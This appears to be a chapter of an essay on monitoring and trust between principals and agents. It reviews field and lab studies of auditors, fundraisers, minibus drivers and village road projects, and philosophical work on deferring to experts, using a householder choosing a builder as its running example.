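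Each player began with 10 points. The principal could send any number of them to an agent, who received three points for each one sent. The principal also said how many points he wanted back, and the agent then returned as many as she liked. If the principal sent all 10 and the agent returned 20, they would both finish with 20.

In half of the experiment, the principal could also threaten the agent with a fine of 4 points for returning less than he asked. A selfish agent will return up to 4 points to avoid this fine, so the principal could send 2 points, demand 4 back, and leave each player with 12. This is better for him than the 10 he would keep by trusting nobody, but much worse than the 20 he could get from a trustworthy agent.

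Agents were least trustworthy when the principal threatened the fine, more trustworthy when no fine was available, and most trustworthy when he could have threatened it but didn't. An agent faced the same payoffs whether the fine was unavailable or the principal chose not to threaten it, so the difference between those two cases must come from how she saw his choice. Fehr and List think agents were returning a kindness.

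Even so, only 40 per cent of the executives and 20 per cent of the students chose not to threaten the fine when they could, although threatening it cost them money on average. Fehr and List call this a puzzle. The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students, contrary to the expectation that business selects for selfishness.

The experiment tested a fine rather than monitoring. The principal always found out how much the agent had returned, so every agent was watched. A householder who openly chose not to send a surveyor would presumably also earn some goodwill. But he would be giving up information as well as a threat, and if the builder were selfish, the householder might not find out for years.

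### What fundraisers did when the checks stopped

Nagin and colleagues studied telephone fundraisers doing their ordinary jobs, collecting pledges for charities at 16 sites run by one company. The company paid them more if they got more pledges, and paid them before the money came in, so they could earn more by inventing donors. To catch this, head office rang back some of the people who had supposedly pledged. It deducted any bad pledges from the fundraiser's pay, and could eventually dismiss someone with an unusually large number. Each of these calls cost as much as the original one, and the chief executive wanted to know how few the company could make.

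In June 1994 the company cut the share of pledges it checked from 10 to 5 per cent at twelve sites. At the other four it raised the real share to 25 per cent, but reported only some of the results to the staff and their supervisors. At times it reported none, so it looked to the staff as if nobody was checking. Neither the fundraisers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

When reported checks stopped completely, suspicious pledges rose the following week by about 3 for every 100 genuine ones. Over the whole study, they averaged about 2 per 100. A pledge counted as suspicious if, for example, the phone number was disconnected or the supposed donor denied having pledged. Whether donors changed their minds was a matter of luck, and the number who did so didn't jump at the site where the reports first stopped. This is good evidence that the extra suspicious pledges were mostly deliberate.

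The fundraisers had plenty of ways to find out. Nagin and colleagues estimate that someone who invented four pledges a week would still have a one in four chance of a clean report under the old system. But if three such people compared notes, the chance that all of them would have clean reports under that system was less than 2 per cent.

Most fundraisers didn't take advantage. At that first site, only 16 of the 39 surveyed made more suspicious calls in the second week than in the first. In a larger sample from later weeks, the typical fundraiser made almost none, while those near the top of the range made several a week.

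Fundraisers' opinions of the company help explain who cheated. Just before the experiment, they answered a survey about whether the company cared about its staff, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. For every suspicious call that head office failed to report one week, fundraisers with worse than average opinions of the company made 1.60 suspicious calls the next week, and those with better opinions made 0.89.

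The survey also found that fundraisers who expected to struggle to find another job responded more strongly to getting away with a bad call, with 1.31 suspicious calls the next week against 0.73 for the others. Deterrence can't easily explain this, because dismissal would hurt these fundraisers most, so they should have been the most careful. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of them expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor self-control, and that poor self-control also made them cheat.

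The experiment is strong evidence for deterrence, at least for a large minority of workers, but much weaker evidence against crowding out. The company kept the change secret, so the fundraisers couldn't take the lighter checking as a sign of trust. As far as they could tell, head office had stopped paying attention. If a manager had announced that she was checking less because she trusted them, false pledges might have fallen, or at least risen less.

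The survey result also has more than one possible explanation. Good treatment may have made people honest, in which case the company could reduce cheating by treating everyone better. Or conscientious people may tend to think better of their employers, in which case better treatment would change little.

### People who know when someone will look

An agent who knows exactly when someone will check can be honest only at those times. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018), in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, studied this with pairs of people who played the same trust game many times. In their first study, with 182 participants, the truster got 5 points each round and could pass on some or all of them. The points he passed on quadrupled, and the trustee decided how many to give back. In monitored rounds, the truster learned immediately how many points the trustee had returned. In the other rounds,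 he found out only at the end of the experiment.

When trustees knew in advance which rounds the trusters would see, they cooperated in those rounds and exploited the trusters in the rest. The trusters didn't anticipate this. They saw their partner repeatedly return a fair share, took it as a sign of good character, and sent points in rounds that the partner knew were unobserved.

Schweitzer and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is doing what the other person wants when they can see you and react, from trustworthiness, which is doing it when they can't.

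Announced checks, like constant watching during probation, make honest and dishonest agents look alike. This seriously weakens the idea that watching lets honest agents prove themselves. The trusters' mistake also casts some doubt on earlier findings that monitoring builds trust. In *Trust but Verify* (2005), 210 people played 15 rounds of a trust game with the same partner, and frequent monitoring led trusters to behave more trustingly. More trust benefits both players if the trustee deserves it, but a truster who bases it on a misleading sample will lose money.

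### Tracking devices in Nairobi's minibuses

In the studies described so far, the truster could change how much he checked but not the job itself. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, looked at what happens when he can change both. They studied matatus, the privately owned minibuses that provide most of Nairobi's public transport.

The owner of a matatu hires a driver by the day and sets a target for the fares he must hand over. He keeps anything above the target. If he falls short, the owner expects to get all the fares he collected that day, and may not hire him the next day. She can't see how many passengers he carried or how he drove. A driver stuck in traffic can gain by bumping along the verge to the next stop, because he keeps the extra fares and the owner pays for any repairs.

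Kelley and colleagues fitted tracking devices to 255 matatus (minibuses) whose owners had only one vehicle each. For six months, a randomly chosen half of the owners could use a mobile app to see where the minibus was, how long and how far the driver had driven, and any safety violations, but not the fares. Drivers in both groups knew about the device, so the experiment measures the effect of giving owners the information rather than of having a tracker on board.

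Owners with the app lowered the daily target slightly. Their drivers worked longer hours, collected about the same in fares, and much less often drove in ways that damage the vehicle, such as going off the road. Repair bills fell and profits rose, and by the end of the six months these owners were expanding their businesses.

The drivers worked longer hours, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had lost their wish to work well. But the owners' demands also changed. Under the old target, a driver who took more care risked missing it and losing his job. Once the owner could see how he drove, she could lower the target and ask for more careful driving, so the driver's fear of being seen doesn't explain all of the improvement.

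Much of the owners' gain came at the drivers' expense. Kelley and colleagues used a model of the contract to estimate what it was worth to each side over time. Before monitoring, it was worth about $442 to the driver and $1,116 to the owner. Monitoring added about $41 for the owner and took about $31 from the driver, mainly because his longer, more careful working days were about 20 per cent more burdensome. Together they gained only about $10. Economists would say the driver had been earning an "information rent", an advantage he had because the owner couldn't see what he was doing.

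The app might still help an honest driver. Without it, an owner who receives very little one evening can't tell whether he had few passengers, spent the afternoon asleep or pocketed the fares. The record of hours and distance can at least show that he was driving that afternoon, though not that he handed over all the fares he collected.

Other field studies of skilled or independent workers also find that monitoring helps. Kelley and colleagues report that in a study by Golvine de Rochambeau, monitoring led truck drivers in Liberia to put in more effort. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe tested four practices on airline captains over eight months: monitoring, targets, feedback, and donations to charity for good performance. Monitoring and targets helped most. Airline captains have long training and a good deal of professional pride,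 so monitoring would have been likely to do harm here if it did so anywhere.

### When watching does more good than harm

Field experiments have mostly found that watching people improves what they do, while the clearest evidence that it does harm comes from laboratories. One explanation is that players in laboratory games can't be fired, as most employees can. Another is that people at work expect some checking. A fundraiser who learns on her first day that head office rings donors back has no reason to take the calls personally, whereas a player in Kosfeld and Falk's game knows that her principal chose to restrict her and could have left her free.

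Whether the agent accepts the check as legitimate seems to matter a good deal. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum often did no harm when the two players had agreed on it themselves. Couples therapists likewise advise partners to agree together on any checks after an affair. A householder will probably offend the builder less by writing the surveyor's visits into the contract, before he has any complaint, than by sending for a surveyor in the third week.

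If Frey is right, control does more damage where people deal with each other personally, so it would be riskier for the householder to check on a builder he has known for twenty years than on one he found last month. He also has less need to check on the builder he knows, because they each care what the other thinks of them and will go on meeting. DeMott reports that Frey, Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck found that people in small groups who deal with each other often can keep cooperating out of concern for their reputations, even if they have no inner wish to.

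The third condition is the share of agents who would take advantage of being left alone. The table of minimums shows that the same control can be profitable in a group with many selfish people and lose money in a group with few. This share can also change over time. Bohnet, Frey and Huck found that moderate enforcement of contracts can be worse than either weak or strong enforcement. People choose their partners very carefully when enforcement is weak, and cheating is unprofitable when it is strong. Under moderate enforcement, people feel safe enough to deal with strangers but cheating is still profitable, so cheats become more common. For example, if a town inspects only one building site in fifty, householders might stop asking builders for references even though bad builders have little to fear from the inspections.

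None of these studies separates the risk of getting caught from the message that checking sends in a real job. An experiment could do so by extending the one at the fundraising company. Head office would keep secretly ringing back a quarter of all donors to measure honesty everywhere. It would tell two randomly chosen groups of fundraisers that it would report far fewer bad calls. One group would hear that this was to save money, and the other that their managers trusted them. Both groups would face the same low risk of getting caught, so any difference in false pledges would come from the message.

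The company could run extra checks on two more groups, telling one that the checks are routine for everybody and the other that they are a response to suspected cheating. If people mainly resent distrust, only the second explanation should do harm. To test Sliwka's theory, the company could tell half of each group how rare false pledges are. Workers who follow the crowd would then not have to guess from the checks what their colleagues were doing, so the explanation they heard should matter less.

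The experiment would also have to measure something that nobody had ever checked, such as whether callers describe the charity accurately. Crowding out could make these descriptions less accurate when the company checks more pledges, whereas deterrence theory gives no reason to expect this. The experiment should last at least a year, because resentment may fade as people get used to the checks, or build up slowly as they lose interest in the work. The hardest part might be finding a willing company, since managers would be telling fundraisers how much they trusted them while head office secretly called their donors.

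## Whether monitors report truthfully, and who should have the final say

When a monitor reports nothing wrong, the agent may be honest or the monitor may not have looked. To find out which, someone has to measure the same thing again soon afterwards. Economists have done this for factory chimneys and drains in India and for village roads in Indonesia.

### Auditors who work for the people they audit

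Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules sensibly bar an audit firm from working for the same factory more than three years running, and they let the regulator strike off an auditor who files a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

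Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the auditors' position in several ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
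- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the last quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, engineers repeated some of the readings there too. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories kept within the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

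Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Bribery can't easily explain this, since no factory would pay to look dirtier than it is. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, so these auditors seem to have skipped measurements in addition to being lenient with polluting factories.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

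About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The others had little reason to clean up, since a truthful report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 50 per cent over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than one case in ten, compared with over seven in ten when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

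Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't separate the effects, but they explain why each change might fail alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Repeat measurements wouldn't help much if factories still preferred to hire lenient auditors, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the work. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy payments, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just as the payments began. The repeat measurements also work much like the planted faults in Rahman's theory, because pollution varies unpredictably and an auditor can't guess what the engineers will find.

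Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

A householder who hires a surveyor his builder recommends has a problem similar to that of Gujarat's regulator, and would do better to choose one from a professional register.

### Auditors and neighbours

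Villagers might seem better monitors of a local road than city officials, because they live beside it, will use it, and some of them helped to build it.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared the two in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme and elected a team to buy materials and hire workers. In randomly chosen villages, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

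Olken also tried to get more residents to the meetings where the team accounted for its spending. Villagers there think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides whom to invite. In some villages the researchers sent 300 or 500 extra invitations. In others they attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and read a summary of the replies at the meeting.

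To estimate theft, engineers dug into the finished roads and worked out how much material they contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction and measurement. When he compared the engineers' estimates with the villages' accounts, he found that about 24 per cent of the spending was missing on average.

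The audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending from about 28 to 19 per cent. Other calculations give a reduction of between 5 and 9 percentage points. Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a skipped procedure rather than proof of theft. Their ratings partly agreed with those of Olken's engineers, so they weren't simply selling good reports.

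Some officials may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work building the road. Olken thinks this was more likely nepotism than a sign that the relatives were good workers.

The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, roughly 40 per cent more, but had little effect on total missing spending. They did reduce missing wages, but wages were only about a fifth of the cost of a road. A common fraud was to get people to work for nothing and then bill the project for their wages. A worker who discovers this can demand the money for himself, but if he complains that the gravel is too thin, he makes enemies and shares any improvement with about 2,500 other adults. The invitations reduced missing wages by less where more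 of the workers came from other villages and so couldn't attend.

The comment forms reduced missing spending, by 5 to 9 percentage points, only in villages where they went out through the schools. Where neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending didn't fall, although the comments were more favourable. The heads had probably given the forms to people who already supported the project. Gujarat's factories did much the same when they hired lenient auditors.

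Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and found a pattern that the averages had hidden. They combined the villages that received invitations with those that also received comment forms, and looked at the ones that distributed them through schools. The table gives the average share of spending that was missing:

| | No certain audit | Certain audit |
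|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30% | 19% |
| Invitations through schools | 21% | 20% |

In villages where an audit was not certain, inviting residents to meetings reduced theft nearly as much as auditors did, and Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that it was almost three times as cost-effective. The invitations also led residents to raise more problems at the meetings. Where an audit was certain, the invitations did not reduce theft or lead residents to raise more problems. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that people saw little point in speaking up when auditors would do the job anyway.

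Another explanation is that the auditors had already deterred officials from the thefts that residents would have noticed, leaving less to complain about however hard people looked. The comparison also rests on fairly small groups of villages, so it is weaker evidence than Olken's main result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that two monitors are better than one, since one may stop checking once the other is in place.

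### When the monitor can say no

The auditors in Gujarat and Java could only report. Other monitors can also refuse permission, so they can prevent bad decisions but also delay good ones. In Pakistan, government auditors check officials' purchases before payment. An official who finds the right supplier for printer paper in September may still be waiting for approval in May.

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, studied whether purchasing officers or the auditors who monitor them should have more power. Either side can waste public money. The officer may take a kickback or not bother to look for a good price. The auditor may delay approval, perhaps to get a bribe, and suppliers who expect to wait for their money will charge more. Giving the officer more authority limits the damage the auditor can do but increases the damage the officer can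 do.

Suppose an office needs supplies that should cost £100. If a slow auditor has to approve the purchase, its purchasing officer can add only £5 for himself, but suppliers add £20 because of the delay. If the officer can buy without approval, he adds £12 and the suppliers add £2. The office pays £125 with the auditor's approval and £114 without it, so the officer should have the final say. But if the officer is just as dishonest and the auditor is prompt, so that suppliers add only £4 for the wait, the office pays £109 with approval, and the auditor should keep his veto.

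The trial took place in Punjab, Pakistan. Some officers received more autonomy, including cash they could spend without advance approval. Others could earn bonuses for getting good value, and some had both. Autonomy lowered prices by about 9 per cent without lowering quality, and the gain was larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little on average but helped where the auditor was prompt, since an officer who can't get purchases approved has little control over the price.

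Officials may still need monitoring despite these results. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the trial, recommends combining more freedom for officers with rigorous audits after they buy goods. It also warns that greater autonomy may eventually attract dishonest people to the job. But dishonest people may also be less keen to become auditors once auditors have less power.

Checking afterwards works for printer paper, because an auditor can still compare the price with what other offices paid, but it works badly for foundations, which are buried by then. The householder could therefore let the builder choose her own brick supplier and check the invoices later, but let the surveyor stop the concrete pour. Even then, the householder should choose a surveyor who will come on the day the builder asks.

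### A monitor who is the agent's friend

Random assignment in Gujarat separated auditors from the factories that used to choose them. In many organisations, though, the monitor and the agent are friends. In *Reputable Friends as Watchdogs*, Lee and Persson (2009) mention Bill Gates, who sat on the board of his friend Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. They argue that such friendships can make supervision either worse or better.

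A supervisor who is friends with the agent may ignore his misconduct because she doesn't like to spoil his plans. Lee and Persson call this capture. But the agent may also behave better than he would under a stranger, because he doesn't want to disgrace his friend. They call this loyalization.

In a hypothetical case, a manager would gain 10 from a project that harms the shareholders. A director could find out and stop him, but checking would take time and effort that she counts as a loss of 4. If the project goes ahead, the public will blame her, which would hurt her as much as losing 8. If the two are strangers, she checks, because 4 is less than 8. If they are friends, and each cares half as much about the other as about themselves, stopping him also hurts her by 5, half of what he would lose. Her total loss from stopping him would then be 9, which is more than 8, so she looks away. Her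 disgrace would hurt him by only 4, less than the 10 he would gain, so he goes ahead.

If the blame would hurt her by 30 instead of 8, he would feel half of that, or 15. This is more than he would gain, so he drops the project even if nobody checks, and the friendship that protected him in the first case now protects the shareholders.

Lee and Persson's theory, which they don't test, suggests that a friendly monitor is likely to do harm unless she cares about her reputation and other people can see when things have gone wrong. A famous director may meet both conditions. The Gujarat auditors mostly didn't, because before the trial hardly anyone compared their reports with the true readings. A builder's old friend would also be a poor choice to inspect a trench, because the concrete will hide any fault he lets pass.

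### What an agent learns by getting away with it

A builder who doesn't know how good a surveyor is can find out by cutting a corner and seeing whether he catches it. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020) model this kind of testing in *Monitoring with Career Concerns*. In their model, only a capable monitor can catch cheating, and neither the agent nor the monitor knows whether the monitor is capable. Each time the agent cheats without being caught, both become less confident that he is.

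Suppose a capable surveyor has a 50 per cent chance of catching a month's cheating, an incapable one never catches any, and the builder starts out 80 per cent sure that he is capable. Cheating saves her £1,000 a month. If he catches her, she pays £3,000 and the job ends. As long as he catches nothing, her prospects improve:

| Month of cheating | Chance he is capable | Chance he catches her this month | Average gain this month |
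|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | −£200 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | £0 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | £250 |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | £500 |

A builder who thought only about the first month wouldn't cheat, but one who looks four months ahead might, because the whole plan is worth £50 to her on average, even allowing for the chance of being caught. She accepts a likely loss at the start to learn whether cheating is safe.

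The monitor's own incentives help her. While his reputation is high, nobody cheats, so he cannot earn credit by catching anyone, and he lets his skills decline. Once his reputation has fallen far enough for cheating to begin, he works to keep his skills up. If he still catches nobody, he decides he is probably no good and stops trying. In the model, he could have prevented cheating forever, but it wasn't worth the effort to him.

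The model also implies, less obviously, that an agent is more willing to cheat now if the monitor is keeping his skills up. If she expected his skills to decline, she would do better to wait until he was less likely to catch her.

Marinovic and Szydlowski recommend limiting how long a monitor serves. A builder gains less from testing a surveyor who will leave next month, because she will have to start again with his replacement. In a version of the model with bribery, monitors who have served a long time without catching anyone start to accept bribes, while newer ones refuse. But auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite a three-year limit. Changing the monitor won't help much if each new one also depends on the agent for work.

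The number of agents matters too. If a surveyor watches several builders and can penalise each one separately, each would rather let the others test the surveyor, so they all cheat less. They cheat more if he can only penalise the whole crew, because each builder then bears only part of the penalty for her own cheating.

The telephone fundraisers in Nagin's study behaved roughly as the model predicts, making more suspicious calls in the week after head office had let some pass. Marinovic and Szydlowski point to long-running scandals such as Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, which executives may have known about as early as 2007 but the public discovered only in 2015. Such cases show that fraud can last a long time, but they don't show that the culprits were testing anyone.

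In the model, a monitor recovers his reputation only by catching someone. An employer could help a good monitor by planting faults and announcing how many he finds. If a monitor finds very few, she should replace him before she announces anything.

### From public officials to other agents

In all the field trials, governments were trying to control pollution or spending. The conflict of interest in Gujarat is probably common elsewhere, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. But they expected the best remedy to vary. A large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor, and it may need more than a year to understand a client's books. Reassigning company auditors every year could therefore waste much of what they had learned.

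The Indonesian results depend more on local circumstances. Prosecutions were rare, so the main risks to officials were embarrassment at the village meeting and defeat at the next election. Olken estimated that an audit that was certain to happen would cut missing spending to about 6 per cent where the village head faced an election within two years. These pressures may not apply to a builder from another town, who faces no election and may never see her client's neighbours again.

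It also matters whether anyone can check the monitor's work. Engineers could return to a chimney two weeks later or dig a hole in a road, but no one can observe a babysitter's evening a second time, so parents can't run the equivalent of the Gujarat trial to find out whether their camera gives a true picture.

Even for monitors whose measurements can be repeated, the evidence comes from short trials. Olken followed a single road project in each village, and Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' position for only two years. Olken worried that villages might learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back. An organisation that copies these reforms should therefore still be repeating some of its monitors' measurements in the fifth year, when the people involved have had time to get to know each other.

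## Choosing an agent whose competence you cannot judge

A householder could watch his builder lay every brick and still not know whether the walls will stand. He could check that she came on time and used all the cement he had paid for. But if the trench was too shallow for clay soil near an oak tree, he wouldn't notice, because he doesn't know how deep it should be.

Audits, cameras and spot checks mostly deal with hidden motives, where someone knows what good conduct looks like and needs to find out whether the agent is doing it. When the agent's competence is in doubt, more watching may add nothing. Bonuses and fines don't help much either, because they can make a builder try harder but can't teach her how to build on clay. She may not know what she is missing, and then she will answer her client's questions honestly but get some of them wrong. Shapiro listed the inability to judge the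 work among the circumstances that make trust impersonal, but a householder can have the same trouble with a builder he has known for years.

Suppose a homeowner has two quotes for an extension. His builder would dig an ordinary foundation trench a metre deep. A rival builder says that the nearby oak will dry out the clay and crack the walls unless the extension stands on piles, which would cost £12,000 more. Both sound confident. Either his builder doesn't know enough about clay, or the rival is wrong about the oak, or the rival is knowingly selling unnecessary piles.

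### Deferring to someone whose reasons you can't assess

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that deferring to an expert is often more rational than deciding for oneself, as the householder could do by reading up on soils.

Hardwig points out that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He thinks such a belief is rational if he has good reason to think that somebody else has good reasons for it. These second-hand reasons are odd because they don't strengthen the case for the belief itself. When he learns that a physicist has evidence for relativity, he learns that she knows what she is talking about, but there is no more evidence for relativity than before. A chain of people who defer to each other must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

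Hardwig thinks a layman can be rational to defer to an expert even if he can't gather, assess or even understand the evidence. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. Experts also defer to each other. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who sorted through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they were studying. No one person could have done the experiment, and many co-authors on such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

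A layman who defers to an expert can still raise objections, but only the expert is in a position to judge them. The layman may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good to him. Hardwig concludes that deference undermines a person's intellectual autonomy, and he calls thinking for oneself on every subject a romantic ideal. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues instead that deference follows from autonomy, because people who govern their own thinking conscientiously will believe some things on authority.

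Hardwig's argument applies to someone who has already found an expert, but the householder has two people who claim to be one. Hardwig admits that when experts disagree, a layman may have to suspend judgement or choose on some nonrational basis. The layman can ask other experts whom to believe, as a patient might ask several doctors about the local cardiologists, but then he depends on them as well. The householder can't suspend judgement for long if he wants a roof on before winter.

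### Five kinds of evidence about two experts

Goldman (2001) thinks a novice can sometimes do better than this. *Experts* lists five kinds of evidence that might favour one expert over another: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests, and their track records.

The householder could invite both builders round and listen to them argue. He can't judge most of what they say about soil, but he can notice who has answers. Suppose his builder says that the house next door has an ordinary trench and no cracks, and her rival replies that next door has no tree. If the rival then says that the roots will reach under the new walls and she changes the subject, the rival seems to be ahead. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence that the rival knows more, though it doesn't prove him right. Quick and fluent answers are much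 weaker evidence, since people can practise them. The legal scholar Scott Brewer warns that a confident manner is least informative where people can make good money from it, as expert witnesses do.

He might also ask other builders, but Goldman shows that additional agreement sometimes counts for nothing. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more about the subject by asking any number of his followers.

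Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the householder starts with no idea, and puts the chance that he needs piles at 50 per cent. He thinks a builder like the rival recommends piles for 80 per cent of the houses that need them and 20 per cent of those that don't. The rival's advice is then four times as likely if the house needs piles, so it raises the householder's estimate to 80 per cent. When another builder also recommends piles, the effect depends on how likely he was to agree with the rival in each case:

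| The other builder | Chance he agrees if the house needs piles | Chance he agrees if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges entirely for himself | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Listens to the rival but checks some of it | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Repeats whatever the rival says | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows the rival 40% of the time, right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 80% |

To update his estimate, the householder divides the first percentage by the second and multiplies his odds by the result. In the last two rows the result is 1, so his odds stay the same. The builder in the bottom row often disagrees with the rival, but his agreement is still no evidence that the rival is right, because he is just as likely to agree when the rival is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

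The other builder doesn't have to avoid the rival. He could dig his own test hole, or listen to the rival's reasons, look hard for flaws and find none. Either way, he might have caught a mistake. With the same numbers, two builders who judged for themselves would outweigh ten who repeat what one teacher told them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person, even when they have never influenced each other. Goldman seems right about builders, who may all have read the same manual.

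Credentials have a similar weakness. A college certifies a builder when she has mastered the methods and facts that her examiners consider basic, so her certificate mostly shows that she agrees with them. That is good evidence of her competence if the examiners know their subject. But Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials and much less expertise. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues more broadly that when experts make judgements under uncertainty, they are not significantly more likely to be right than novices and are prone to much the same biases. If that is true of a field, Hardwig's reason for deferring to its experts no longer applies.

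Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A gap that large is a reason for caution, though the companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. Hardwig also allows laymen to refuse to defer to an expert who has something to gain, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter more for laymen than for other experts, who can test the argument itself, whatever the motive behind it.

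Both builders have a financial interest in what they tell the householder. The rival earns more if he sells piles, and the householder's own builder is more likely to get the job if she recommends a cheap trench. Guerrero asks in *Living with Ignorance* what people should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case. One remedy is to ask someone who won't do the work. An engineer who charges the same fee whatever he recommends gains nothing by favoring piles or a trench, though he may still be a poor engineer.

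### Checking answers after the event

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice who can't judge an expert's latest answer may still be able to check earlier ones, he argues, because answers that only experts can judge at first often become obvious to everyone later. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

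Mechanics and doctors can earn trust in the same way, because their customers can see whether the car starts and whether the illness goes away. A long run of successes is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine. Once a novice has found a few real experts this way, he can also give some credit to the people they train or recommend.

How to choose an agent depends on how soon bad work shows and whether the person choosing can check past work. A roof gets its first test in the next storm, but bad foundations may take ten dry summers to crack a wall. A householder could visit extensions that each builder put up on clay fifteen years ago. He should choose the addresses himself, because a builder's own list of satisfied clients may leave out everyone whose walls moved. A juror can't do a similar check, because he can't leave the courtroom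 to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

Goldman admits that his results are mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the question itself, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably give them better justified beliefs. That pessimism fits a juror better than a householder, who has several weeks and can go and ask people in person.

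### Saying what you can be counted on for

So far this section has covered only what the truster can do. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones asks what trustworthy people should do to help him. She begins with "basic trustworthiness". The builder has it towards this client, for this kind of work, if she is competent at the work and would treat his counting on her as a compelling reason to do it. Something more urgent, such as a child in hospital, can still outweigh that reason.

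A builder could have all this and still be no use to clients who can't tell that she has it. Jones therefore describes a richer kind of trustworthiness, in which people also signal reliably what others can count on them for. Saying "Trust me!" doesn't work, because someone who doesn't already trust the speaker has no reason to believe it. People have to show what they can do, for instance by doing something useful before anyone asks. A builder who brings a soil auger to the first meeting gives her client better evidence of her competence than a brochure would.

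To signal her competence, a builder needs skills that have nothing to do with building. She has to know what her client will take as a sign, including things she never meant as one. He may assume that a builder with a new van is successful, or that a woman knows less about concrete. She may need to correct such impressions, even flattering ones. Jones regards it as a kind of disrespect when prejudice stops people from trusting someone they could have trusted.

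An agent also has to know her own limits, or she will promise skills she doesn't have or hide ones she does. When clients can't judge competence, they are most at risk from an agent who misjudges her own. Hawley's overconfident man sincerely signals competence he lacks, so his client would be wrong to call him a liar, even though the signal is false. Jones thinks that friends can help people see themselves more accurately, and that certification boards can do this and also tell outsiders who is competent.

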